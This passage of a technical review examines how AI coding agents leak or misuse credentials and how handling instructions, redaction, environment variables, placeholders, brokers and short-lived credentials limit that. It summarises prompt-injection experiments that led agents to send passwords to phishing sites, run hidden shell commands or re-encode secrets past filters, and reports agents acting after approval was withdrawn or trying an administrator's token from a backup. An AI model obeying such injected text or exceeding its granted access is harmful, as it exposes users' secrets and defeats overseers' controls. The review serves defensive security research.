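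GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate fell by 31.3 points and its task completion rate rose by 46.9 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell by 10.5 points, but its completion rate also fell, by 56.3 points. A team that tested the policy on one of these models would have learned almost nothing about its effect on the other. Each figure is based on 32 scenarios run three times, so the small changes for Opus and in Sonnet's leak rate mean little.

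Part of the benefit also came from information rather than the rule, because agents under the vault policy received the official domains and agents with no added instruction did not. Given the same information and a simpler instruction to compare domains, Gemini completed 71.9 percent of the genuine tasks and leaked in 12.5 percent of the phishing cases. The policy's strict wording therefore seems to have stopped Gemini from completing genuine tasks, for a fairly small gain in safety.

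The policy did help Gemini in another test, where a phishing message concerned a necessary task that the agent could complete safely through the genuine site. Gemini did this in 34.4 percent of cases under the policy and 2.2 percent without guidance. GPT-5-mini stayed at about 27 percent either way, and Opus 4.8 never did it.

CredLeakBench tests where agents send secrets, not whether they repeat them. An agent that signed in at the right site and then quoted the password in its report to the user would get a perfect score.

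A model can also disclose a protected value to a tool. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fill in a tool call for a customer whose profile the models could see. A written policy prohibited disclosing some of the profile, while other text in the context called for it. The models included protected details in 66.7 percent of calls under the weakest of four policies and in 26.7 percent under the strongest. Under the strongest policy, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the three Claude models still disclosed details in 8 of 18 calls. The percentages are rough because the whole test had only 120 calls, and it used invented ages and incomes rather than credentials. Still, the test reveals a weakness in any rule that covers only replies. The details were in the tool call's arguments, which many interfaces don't display, so the user could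 have read a reply that contained none of them.

### Traces in text that never contains the secret

A model can avoid repeating a secret value and still reveal information about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one that matched a given word. No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right in 64 to 79 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

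Holtzman and West also told the models to actively hide the word by avoiding every theme or image associated with it. Guessers could then almost never name the word from scratch. But most models avoided the word so thoroughly that the guesser in the two-story test now tended to choose the wrong story. When the word was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8 percent of the time, so someone who reversed every answer would have been right more than 90 percent of the time.

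Little of this should carry over to a database password, because a random string doesn't suggest a place and characters the way "lighthouse" does. Holtzman and West acknowledge that they used single English words and creative writing, and that more constrained tasks may leak less. Short jokes leaked nothing, and of the five models that wrote five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 revealed the word. A migration script allows even less creative freedom. The result probably applies better to passwords made of words, and to facts about a secret, such as which supplier a key belongs to.

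Fairoze and colleagues tested models with random secret numbers. The models refused every direct request for the number, but their harmless answers to other requests still varied slightly with it. A program trained on one model's outputs could learn this pattern. At best, it recovered the whole of a four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 percent of trials. For eight-digit numbers, it got at most 41 percent of the individual digits right, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Two of the eight models revealed nothing when the number had four or more digits.

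The proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a value tends to avoid it, and the avoidance reveals information about the value. Stronger instructions can therefore increase the leak. With Opus, the program did no better than guessing when the instruction was terse, but got 64.3 percent of the digits right when it was long and insistent. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked under every wording.

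An API key is much longer than eight digits and usually contains letters, and Fairoze and colleagues did not test free-text secrets. An attacker would also have to know which model was in use and collect answers from the assistant that held the secret. A plain copy of the migration password in a transcript is a far greater worry. The finding matters more for short values such as PINs, and it is a reason to write a brief, factual instruction instead of a page of warnings.

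### What an instruction is worth

A handling instruction takes only a sentence to write, and it can apply in situations that nobody foresaw. A filter looks for patterns that its programmer anticipated, such as the exact password in a log. An agent told to use the password in only one command may also keep it out of a diagram, a re-encoded copy or a form in a newly installed tool. Instructions also change behaviour in practice. In Dhuri's experiment, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model found an access token in the project and used it in all five runs without the rules file. With the file, the token never reached the service. However, five runs is a very small sample, and in one run with the file the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup instead, and a technical barrier blocked the attempt.

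However, models differ in how far they apply an instruction beyond its wording. The CredLeakBench agents that checked the domain and then sent a password over an unencrypted connection followed their instruction exactly. A person would probably have understood the rule's purpose and stopped.

The main objection is that a model can't be the enforcement point for a rule about its own behaviour. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists such safeguards among four classes of failure that recur in real incidents, because content that subverts the agent can also subvert the safeguard. In the migration, only the model determines whether it follows the sentence about the password or the injected line on the help page. Fairoze and colleagues also tried prompt injection on personal assistants that had never disclosed a nine-digit identity number when asked for it. They obtained the full number in 52 of 70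 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice, while the technical barrier blocked all eleven forbidden requests that reached it. But because of an error in the test script, agents with the rules file always ran behind the barrier when they faced a forbidden web request, so Dhuri couldn't measure the file's effect alone.

The objection is decisive against an attacker but much weaker against carelessness. If an agent is about to paste the connection string into its report by mistake, a reminder may well be enough to stop it. Nobody seems to have measured how often such reminders work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which reviews research on code written by AI, holds that prompting alone does not reliably change what models generate, and points out a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic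 development conditions. An experiment could release the same password to many agents, give half of them the handling instruction, and count the copies in replies, files, commands and commits.

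## Technical restrictions: keeping the value out of the model's sight

Software can enforce a restriction that would otherwise depend on the agent following a handling instruction. In the migration, the script should be able to log in to the database without the agent ever reading the connection string. Four methods partly achieve this, and the table lists them by how much the agent can still read, from most to least.

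| Method | Where the password exists as plain text | How the agent could still read it |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting output | In the script's process, and in its output until a filter has run | In any form that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Loading the value into a command's environment | In the memory of the command and of every program it starts | By printing one variable |
| Resolving a placeholder in a separate process | In the wrapper that resolves it and the command that the wrapper starts | Through a command that prints what it receives |
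| Having a broker make the request | In the broker | By breaking into the broker, or from a response that repeats the password |

### Why an instruction doesn't stop a script from printing

Suppose the developer has told the agent never to repeat the password, and the agent obeys. The migration script then fails to connect, and the database library prints an error message that includes the whole connection string, with the password in it. The agent's instructions have no effect on what the script prints, and the output goes into the model's context because the agent needs it to determine whether the command worked.

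*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measured how often this happens in skills, which can contain scripts as well as written instructions. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and filtered it for text and code that handle credentials. They ran the 3,156 that remained in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with fake credentials, then reviewed by hand the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

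In the sample, 520 skills (3.1 percent) had confirmed credential exposures. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 exposed credentials through developers' carelessness. Those 437 had 1,371 separate issues, 73.5 percent of which were secrets that a script printed or logged, typically through a debugging line that the developer had forgotten to remove. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones.

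The 73.5 percent is a share of issues. The number of skills that printed secrets was 352, about 2 percent of the sample. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate from a scan of all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub. The scanner flagged 433 skills in which a credential seemed to reach a print command, but only 22 of these printed a secret. The others printed things like a server's address or the name of a key. A sample of weaker candidates suggested about 125 more leaks, which would bring the total to roughly 0.3 percent of the registry.

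The two studies used different registries and methods. Li and colleagues point out that running a skill reveals secrets that appear only at run time, which reading its code can miss. Printed secrets seem uncommon in published skills, though how uncommon is unclear. Neither study covers scripts that an agent writes for itself, such as the migration script.

### Redacting output

Redaction removes secrets from text before the model reads it, and the SkillsMP researchers recommend that agent frameworks apply it to everything a script prints. A small secret store called secretctl already does this. Its *Security Model (AI-Safe Access)* explains that the program waits until a command has finished, compares the output with every stored secret and replaces each match with a label. The error message from the failed migration would then show a label in place of the password.

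The filter recognises only exact matches, so it misses a secret that has been re-encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal, a secret split across two lines, and a part of a secret. Some of these cases can arise without an attacker. A connection string written as a web address has to encode certain characters, such as an @ sign in the password, so a filter that knows only the original password would miss the encoded one. An agent following injected instructions could also encode the password deliberately, and secretctl lists this as a threat it does not mitigate.

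A cruder filter catches more but can leave the agent unable to do its work. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, tested several ways to rewrite an agent's transcript on the developer's machine before it goes to the model's provider. The simplest replaced each sensitive value with a generic label. On 200 simulated tasks, four models succeeded 93.5 to 100 percent of the time with the original text and 2.5 percent of the time with the labels. An agent that sees only a label may conclude that the credential is missing, or write a command that no longer makes sense. The labels replaced file paths as well as secrets, though, so redacting only a password would probably lower the success rate far less.

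SlotGuard, the tool that Xia and Park built, replaces a secret with a fake value in the same format. If the agent uses the fake value in a command, SlotGuard puts the real one back just before the command runs. The four models completed 89.5 to 100 percent of the tasks with this method.

Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Two simpler replacement methods still let 23.5 percent through, because some secrets were in pieces or embedded in other text. The full version of SlotGuard, which tracks such fragments, let none through. This is a good result, but the researchers knew where the secrets were, and they don't claim that SlotGuard would detect every secret in real work.

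### Loading the value into a command's environment

Redaction acts after a secret has appeared in text. An environment variable can deliver the secret without putting it in text. The agent writes the variable's name, such as `$DATABASE_URL`, and the shell fills in the value when the command runs.

NoxKey, a secret manager for macOS, uses what it calls an encrypted handoff:

1. The agent calls a tool with the name of a secret. NoxKey checks which programs led to the request, to find out whether an AI tool is among them.
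2. The developer confirms with a fingerprint.
3. NoxKey encrypts the secret with a one-time key and passes it to a helper program on the same machine. The helper decrypts it and writes a short script to a temporary folder.
4. The tool returns one line, a command to run that script. Only this line enters the context.
5. The agent runs the line. The script puts the secret into an environment variable and deletes itself. If the agent never runs it, another process deletes it after 120 seconds.

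The migration can now connect to the database, although the password has never appeared in the conversation. The password exists in the memory of the agent's shell and, briefly, in the temporary script.

NoxKey acknowledges its main weakness, that the agent can still print the variable after the handoff, but its claim to have made accidental exposure impossible is too strong. Listing the environment is an ordinary debugging step, and an agent in Dhuri's experiment exposed four API keys this way. An agent could also open the temporary script instead of running it, since the agent works under the same user account. Every program the agent starts from that shell also inherits the variable, including any malicious package the migration script loads.

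Experiments by Li and colleagues show how an attacker might reach such a variable. They hid shell commands in content that an agent had to process, such as the field for a traveller's destination. The agent, which used GPT-4o mini, copied this content into a command. The hidden command ran in 48.5 percent of 200 skills, almost always because the agent's own shell executed it before the skill started. The sample contained only skills the scanner had flagged as vulnerable, and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the rate may not hold for current agents. But a command that runs in the agent's shell can read every variable there, including the migration password.

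A narrower version gives the variable to one command instead of the whole shell. secretctl does this. It also blocks commands that list the environment, such as `printenv`, and redacts the permitted command's output. In the migration example, this would stop the accidental listing but not a script that reads the variable and prints it in Base64, and the agent writes the script.

### Resolving a placeholder in a separate process

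With a placeholder, the agent writes a reference to the secret, and a separate process replaces the reference with the value when it starts the command. The agent's shell therefore doesn't hold the secret either.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a way to keep secret values from the model in Secrets Manager, its online store for secrets. An agent that can use a developer's AWS account could otherwise request a password and receive it as plain text. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a skill, which gives the agent instructions to use references in place of secret values, and a hook that blocks direct retrieval.

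The skill is a handling instruction that forbids the agent to fetch secret values and shows it how to write a reference instead, such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db-creds:SecretString:password}}`. The agent passes a command containing the reference to a wrapper script called `asm-exec`. In the migration, `asm-exec` would replace the reference with the password from Secrets Manager and then run the command. The conversation would contain the reference and whatever the migration printed.

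The hook, which is the technical restriction, is a small program that the coding agent runs before each tool call. It rejects calls that would retrieve a secret directly, whether from the command line, through a script, through an MCP tool or from the AWS program that caches secrets on the developer's machine. When the hook rejects a call, the agent receives a message that points it to `asm-exec`. If the agent loses the skill's instructions when the application compacts a long session, the hook still stops the forbidden call, and the agent can relearn the right method from the message.

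When AWS (2026) announced the feature in June, it claimed that the two parts together ensure that plaintext secrets never appear in the model's context, session logs or agent memory. In its documentation, however, AWS calls the design "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and warns that it can't prevent every workaround.

The documentation is right, and some workarounds aren't hard to find. `asm-exec` puts the password into any command it receives, so an agent that used it to run `echo`, which prints its input, would get the password back as output. As AWS presents it, one example in the skill writes a resolved password into a configuration file in a temporary folder, and the agent could open that file afterwards. The password also becomes part of the running command's arguments, which can appear in a list of running processes. Xia and Park describe a key that entered an agent's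 transcript in a similar way, when a debugging command listed the full command line of a running experiment.

A more basic limit of the hook is that `asm-exec` needs permission to read the secret and runs on the same machine and under the same account as the agent. A direct request that the hook fails to recognise may therefore succeed. The hook also loads only when a session starts, so installing it mid-session gives no protection until the next one. AWS recommends combining the feature with narrow account permissions and a record of who retrieves which secret, neither of which depends on recognising a forbidden command.

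The agent framework OpenClaw fills in placeholders later, when a request leaves the machine. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, a person types the secret into a masked field and can edit the list of servers that may receive it. Commands get a meaningless placeholder, so printing the variable or listing the processes would reveal nothing useful. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real value only if the request is going to a server on the list.

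This works only for HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, so it is available for most web services. A PostgreSQL database uses its own protocol, so the developer would have to store the migration password as an ordinary variable, which OpenClaw describes as readable by the agent.

### Having a broker make the request

A broker is a program that holds the secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent asks for an operation, and the broker adds the credential, makes the request and returns the response. For deployments that need high security, Anthropic suggests using a broker that runs outside the agent's environment, so that the key stays protected if something goes wrong inside. 1Password applies a similar idea when it fills in web sign-in forms for an agent.

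Separating the broker from the agent matters as much as having a broker. If both run under one user account, the agent may be able to read the broker's files. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes running the agent in a sandbox, with the broker outside it on the host computer. The agent gets only the text `proxy-managed` in place of the credential. However, one OAuth setting sends the real token into the sandbox, so a team has to check its configuration before relying on the isolation.

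*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a broker for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found twelve API keys in one agent's shell settings, and a file with all of another agent's credentials that any program on its machine could read. In the new design, each agent runs next to a second container (a separate package of running software) that holds the keys and forwards requests. The second container also limits which services the agent can reach and how often it can call them. Maiti, an executive at the company, concludes that an attacker who takes over an agent can use the broker but can't get the keys.

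For the migration, the broker has to support the database's protocol. The company hoop.dev sells such a gateway and explains how to register a PostgreSQL database with it, so that the gateway stores the login. The agent would send the gateway the command that adds the column, and the gateway would log in to the database and pass the command on. The password would exist as plain text only in the gateway. The migration script would never have it, so an error message from the agent's side of the connection couldn't contain it.

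In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker for web services. It gives an agent's code only the name of a connector, a record that links a stored credential to one server. The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. In each, they gave a program the connector and ran a fixed set of checks, having written down the expected results beforehand.

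All 16 checks came out as expected. With the GitHub connector, a request succeeded although the program had no credential and added none. The researchers looked for the credential in the program's environment variables, in its own copy of the request and in twelve files where programs often keep keys, and found nothing. Requests to three services that send back whatever they receive contained no credential either. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication because the vault adds the GitHub credential only to requests to GitHub.

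The FRED connector failed because the vault sent the key in a header (a labelled line at the top of a request), but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and no credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues report this as a failure with a safe outcome. A broker can keep a key secret and still use it wrongly, as the vault did here.

The evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers tested their own company's product, and they describe the study as small and not a certification. Because the FRED request failed, only one successful call, to GitHub, supports the finding that the vault can authenticate a request while hiding the key. The search for leaked credentials relied on known patterns, which can miss unfamiliar formats. The researchers didn't test what happens if GitHub's server redirects a request to another address, or if an attacker controls the server that legitimately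 receives the key.

### Using the access without seeing the key

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many privileges. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the order is plausible because a vault doesn't narrow what the key permits.

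An example in AWS's documentation keeps a PostgreSQL password out of the agent's context, but its command retrieves ten rows from a table called users, so running it would put those users' details into the context. With the migration, an injected instruction could make the agent copy or delete the whole table, and a broker that checks only the requester's identity would log in and pass the command on. PostgreSQL also lets an account change its own password, so an agent could replace a password it had never seen with one it knew.

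Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, which someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. The remedy is to limit that authority. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the broker gives each agent a short-lived token that lists what the agent may do, and an agent that delegates part of its work can't pass on more rights than it has. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model. The broker blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft and a confused deputy attack. An attacker who fully controls an agent can still do everything that agent's token allows.

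How much an agent can still do with a credential it can't see depends on how finely its permissions can be divided. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner can add a column, and the owner can also delete the table, so no database account would let the agent do one without the other. For the migration, the broker would have to read each command and accept only the one that adds the column.

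## Expiry: when permission ends, when a credential dies and how long copies last

Even a narrow permission becomes a risk if it never ends. An agent that keeps its access after finishing the migration could still read an injected instruction tomorrow and act on it. Expiry shortens the time in which this can happen. However, once an agent receives a secret, its permission, the credential and any copies can each last for a different length of time, and ending one doesn't end the others.

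Suppose the developer approves the release of the connection string at 14:00, and Agent Vault's approval window is 15 minutes.

| Clock | Who sets it | When it stops in the migration | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval window | The developer, in Agent Vault's configuration | 14:15 | The password the agent already has |
| Credential lifetime | The database's administrator | Never, because the password is static | Only connections that are already open |
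| Life of the copies | Whoever runs each disk, log or server | After 30 days for the transcript on her laptop, by default | The password, if the database still accepts it |

The end of permission is easy to confuse with the end of the credential itself. Agent Vault's setting for the approval window is called `ttl`, short for "time to live", and other secret managers use the same name for the credential's lifetime. A developer who sets Agent Vault's `ttl` to 15 could reasonably believe that the password will stop working after 15 minutes.

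### Agent Vault's approval windows

By default, Agent Vault asks for approval every time. A team can instead set a window, which loonshoot describes as a permission cache. Agent Vault stores the developer's permission but not the secret, which it fetches from the password manager for each request. If the window runs from 14:00 to 14:15, the agent can call the tool any number of times in those 15 minutes. No approval link appears on the developer's phone, and the log marks each release as automatically approved.

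After 14:15, the closed window restricts only an agent that needs a value it has lost or never had. Shortening the window from 60 minutes to 15 therefore doesn't remove any value the agent has already received.

For that reason, the scope of a window can matter more than its length. By default, approving the connection string lets the agent fetch only that string again. A team can also apply the window to a whole vault, so that one tap approves access to every secret in it. If the agent reads the help page with the injected instruction at 14:10, it could collect all of them before the window closes. loonshoot recommends this setting only for development secrets.

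The suggested windows are also longest for the agents that people watch least. loonshoot proposes 15 minutes for a long session on the developer's own machine, 30 for an agent on a remote machine and 60 for an automated build, so that the build can finish without stopping for another approval.

NoxKey, the macOS secret manager, has a similar feature that lets the agent itself request a four-hour session when it first asks for a secret. NoxKey's *Using MCP to Give AI Agents Safe Access to Secrets* explains that the session works only for the terminal process that started it and the programs running under it, so a thief can't copy it to another computer. Secrets marked "strict" still need a fingerprint every time. But NoxKey calls an active session an implicit credential, because an attacker who takes over that terminal gets the same access without a fingerprint check.

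### Passwords issued for one task

A leaked copy of a credential keeps working until the service rejects it. For a database, a secret manager such as HashiCorp Vault can limit that time by creating a temporary account for each task.

1. The program that runs the agent proves its identity to the secret manager, for example with a certificate issued to that machine.
2. The secret manager has an administrator's account on the database. It uses this to create a new account with a random password, the permissions needed for the task and an expiry time 15 minutes away.
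3. The agent receives the new connection string and runs the migration.
4. After 15 minutes the database rejects the password, and the secret manager deletes the account.

If an agent has written a database connection string into a log, a script and a commit, all three copies stop working when the password expires. Nobody has to find them or even know they exist. A handling instruction or a filter has to work everywhere a copy might be made, whereas expiry only requires the database to refuse one password.

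Password expiry leaves two gaps. PostgreSQL checks a password's expiry only at login, so a connection opened at 14:14 stays open until someone closes it. An expired connection string still contains the server's address, which may help an attacker. However, an agent can't extend its access by changing the account's password, because an ordinary account can't move its own expiry date.

Web services usually issue tokens that expire, like the 3,600-second OAuth token in the standard by Jones and Hardt. Agents can get such tokens through token exchange standards, which let a program trade one token for another with a shorter life or fewer permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* treats short-lived issuance, automatic rotation (regular replacement of keys and secrets) and revocation as separate requirements, because a system can meet one without the others. It found none of them in the default settings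 of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did provide short-lived tokens, with partial support for rotation and revocation. The researchers work for a company that sells such controls. They assessed the protocol from its specification, so actual MCP servers may do worse.

Astrix Security's *Astrix researchers uncover credential risk in the majority of MCP servers* describes a 2025 analysis of more than 5,200 public code repositories, in which 53 percent of MCP servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

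Hush Security searched about 82,000 public configuration files for MCP credentials and published its figures in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, 80 percent of the credentials with a defined expiry policy did not expire by default. Among the secrets written directly into the files, 24 percent were of types that give broad access and never expire.

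These figures describe the defaults for types of credential. An owner may have set an expiry date on a particular key or revoked it since, and Hush didn't test whether any of the secrets worked. The 80 percent also leaves out credentials without a defined policy, which could be a large group, since 55 percent of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identified a vendor. Hush, a security company, also benefits from alarming numbers. The default still matters a lot, because a developer who pastes a key into a configuration file to get a tool working probably won't go back to set an expiry date.

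### Renewal without an end

An agent that works for three hours with 15-minute passwords needs twelve of them. A program usually fetches each replacement shortly before the old one expires, without asking anyone. In OAuth, for example, it does this with a refresh token.

If the agent can renew the password itself, the 15-minute expiry limits only what a thief can do with a copy of one password. The agent keeps its access for as long as renewal works, and so does a thief who steals the means of renewal. The Google Workspace skill that printed both its access token and its refresh token leaked the means of renewal along with the temporary credential.

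Agent Vault has the same problem with the service account token it needs to read from 1Password. loonshoot's setup instructions put that token in the coding agent's configuration file. An agent that can open the file may be able to use the token to read from 1Password directly, with no approval page and no window. Setting every window to zero would not prevent this. The instructions say that no secrets ever touch the disk in the 1Password setup, but this token is stored there.

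Cloud platforms can reduce the risk from stolen files. A company can assign a role to a machine or a task, and the platform then supplies temporary credentials to the programs running there, so no permanent key has to be stored in a file. But an agent with a shell on that machine can request new credentials for as long as the machine keeps the role.

An agent's access has a real end date only if something outside the agent's control refuses the next renewal. The secret manager can cap the total time, renew only while the task is open, or require new approval after a set number of renewals. Another safeguard is to bind the token to the agent's identity, as the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does. A stolen token then works only if the thief can also present that identity.

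### Revocation needs someone to notice

Expiry ends access at a time fixed in advance. Revocation ends it earlier and requires someone to learn of a leak, identify the credential and cancel it at the service.

A credential can be exposed for months before it is cancelled, even if the cancelling itself is quick. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes a Microsoft credential that the UK's Planning Inspectorate had left visible on GitHub for 18 months. It gave read and write access across the organisation's whole Microsoft 365 system. The Inspectorate said that its monitoring had caught a researcher's test and that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report.

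Automatic detection shortens the time a leaked key stays dangerous, though not always by enough. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test that put 75 working AWS keys in private repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and twelve hours. GitHub's scanner reported the keys to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions, but this took between 4.5 and 9 hours. A key with a one-hour lifetime would have expired well before then.

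Many owners never revoke leaked keys. Truffle Security searched a public collection of code from GitHub and found 543,699 credentials that still worked, including 11,465 connection strings for PostgreSQL. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that the median one had been exposed for more than two years. Truffle Security (2026), writing about leaked AWS keys, suggests this is because the typical key opens an abandoned experiment that costs its owner almost nothing. Median spending in July was three cents, though 50 of the accounts spent more than $1,000. Most owners of forgotten keys would hardly have noticed if the keys had expired by default.

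Deleting a file doesn't revoke the secret in it, though some people believe it does. Git, which records a project's history, keeps the earlier versions. Hush searched the history of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials and found 243 in which someone had removed a secret from the current file but an earlier version still had it. The copy in the history is harmless only after the provider cancels the old key.

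Withdrawing an approval may not stop an agent from acting on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied cases where an owner withdraws an approval after the agent has seen it but before the agent acts. Three models fixed software bugs and then published the results to a production system. In twelve cases the owner had withdrawn permission to publish. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all twelve releases, while one that checked the approval again at publication accepted none.

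The models did not reliably check whether their permission was valid. In a separate test, their instructions stated the authorisation rule, but when nobody notified them of a change, all five mostly completed the task without valid permission, even when they could have checked. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models and a smaller share by the other two. In the migration, closing Agent Vault's window early or deciding at 14:05 to withdraw the approval therefore has no effect unless the decision reaches the database or a broker in front of it.

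### How long copies last

How long copies last is the hardest of the three to control, because each copy lasts as long as the system that holds it. The agent's context may end with the session, but the transcript stays on the laptop, and a copy in Git history has no end date. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found exposed secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handoff notes that developers had committed to GitHub. An agent's memory is meant to carry over between sessions, so a password stored there may reappear in later work.

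Public copies also persist. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a crawl of 10 million web pages that found 1,748 different credentials, which stayed exposed for twelve months on average.

A team can reduce how long copies last by deleting transcripts sooner or clearing an agent's memory, which is worth doing for static passwords. But it can't delete a copy that a thief already has or one that it doesn't know about. A short credential lifetime makes both kinds of copy useless, provided the thief doesn't use the credential before it expires.

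### An illustrative calculation

The benefit of a short lifetime depends on how quickly thieves act. In a much simplified, illustrative model, a credential works for L hours and a copy leaks at a random moment in that time. The thief's time to first use follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so the chance that a thief who hasn't yet used the copy will do so in the next minute stays the same however long they have waited.

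If r hours remain when the copy leaks, the chance that the thief uses it in time is 1 − e^(−r). Because the leak happens at a random moment, r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and L. Averaging over those values gives the chance of use before expiry:

1 − (1 − e^(−L)) / L

The chance is about 12 percent for a lifetime of 15 minutes, 37 percent for one hour and 89 percent for nine hours. For very short lifetimes it is close to L/2, so halving the lifetime halves the risk. With a static password, L has no limit and the chance approaches 100 percent.

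When a secret leaks in a popular public place, the average time to first use can be much shorter than one hour. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the security company Entro posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use them came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. In Codatus' test, the earliest use came 6 minutes after a repository went public, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes.

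Thieves are faster still once they have the file. For CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), a researcher set up a decoy AI server with AWS keys in its files and measured the time between an intruder reading a key and its first use. This took 30 to 105 seconds in six cases and 37 minutes in a seventh. These times don't include how long the keys were on the server before an intruder read them.

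The table applies the model to these measurements. It keeps the exponential distribution for Entro's average but uses a fixed delay for the other two sets of times, because they cluster closely. With a fixed delay of d, the thief succeeds if at least d of the lifetime L remains, which has a probability of 1 − d/L.

| Time from leak to first use | 15-minute lifetime | 1-hour lifetime | 9-hour lifetime |
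|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1 hour (assumed) | 12% | 37% | 89% |
| Mean of 17 minutes (Cabra) | 34% | 72% | 97% |
| Always 8 minutes (Codatus) | 47% | 87% | 99% |
| Always 90 seconds (CyberDesserts) | 90% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A 15-minute lifetime is therefore weak protection against an automated thief already watching the place where the copy appears. A five-minute key would have expired before the first visitor arrived in Codatus' test, but the thieves that CyberDesserts observed could easily have stolen it before it expired.

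Assuming that the copy leaks at a random moment also makes short lifetimes look safer than they are. An agent usually asks for a password because it is about to use it, so copies probably form early. If the copy leaks at the start, the chances in the original model rise from 12 to 22 percent for a 15-minute lifetime and from 37 to 63 percent for a one-hour lifetime.

How quickly thieves exploit a leaked credential depends heavily on where it leaks, and some go unused for hours or days. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that someone used a decoy credential on npm, a registry of software packages, within a minute. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that in a test by Clutch Security, thieves found keys on GitHub within minutes but took several hours on the Python registry PyPI. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks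 internet attacks, found that nobody tested some of his leaked keys until days later.

The first use of an exposed key may do no harm. Of the 139 times that outsiders used Codatus' keys, 134 only checked that the key worked. The other five, all from one computer, also listed what the account contained. A thief who checks a key at once and returns the next day would find that a 15-minute credential had expired. But *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found AWS keys in a public storage folder and gained full control of the account in under ten minutes.

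All these tests used AWS keys or decoys in places that strangers could reach. Copies made by agents mostly sit in transcripts on laptops, and none of the tests measured how long such a copy sits there before someone steals it. Short lifetimes should protect those copies much better. If a transcript is kept for 30 days and malware copies it at a random moment in that time, the chance that a 15-minute password in it still works is 15 minutes divided by 30 days, or about 1 in 2,900. For a nine-hour password it is 1 in 80. This calculation doesn't apply to malware that was already running on the laptop when the agent received the password, because that malware can act as quickly as CyberDesserts' intruders did.

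### What expiry cannot undo

Expiry prevents further use of a credential but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it. Santos-Grueiro calls the result a durable effect, such as a sent message, an updated account, a change to a repository or newly deployed software. The last chance to prevent a durable effect is when the service carries out the action. If the agent deletes the users table at 14:05 and the password expires at 14:15, the table can only be restored from a backup.

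Disclosure is just as permanent. An agent that sends the customers' addresses to a stranger cannot take them back, and Santos-Grueiro says that rechecking an approval cannot protect information already disclosed.

A thief undermines expiry most by creating a new key, because it lets them keep access after the original credential expires. In May 2026 an intruder got into a decoy server with a weak password and installed their own login key within 22 seconds, according to a timeline published by the SANS Internet Storm Center. Changing the password afterwards would not have removed that key, and the owner of a real server would have needed to know about the key to delete it.

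A temporary credential should therefore not be able to create other credentials. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can withhold the right to create accounts from the migration's temporary account. A less obvious way to keep access is through a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes. An account that controls a table may be able to attach one, and an injected trigger could keep altering new customers' records long after the account expired.

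Santos-Grueiro proposes limiting what an approval allows as well as how long it lasts. An approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, and the service that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same step. A reservation to add one column to the users table could not be used to delete the table, and a thief who copied it afterwards could not use it at all, even at 14:02. Unused reservations also expire. In tests on an ordinary computer and on cloud machines, this added less than a thousandth of a second on average to operations that took about fifty times as long. Describing every action exactly is the harder part, and the check misses any action that reaches the database by another route.

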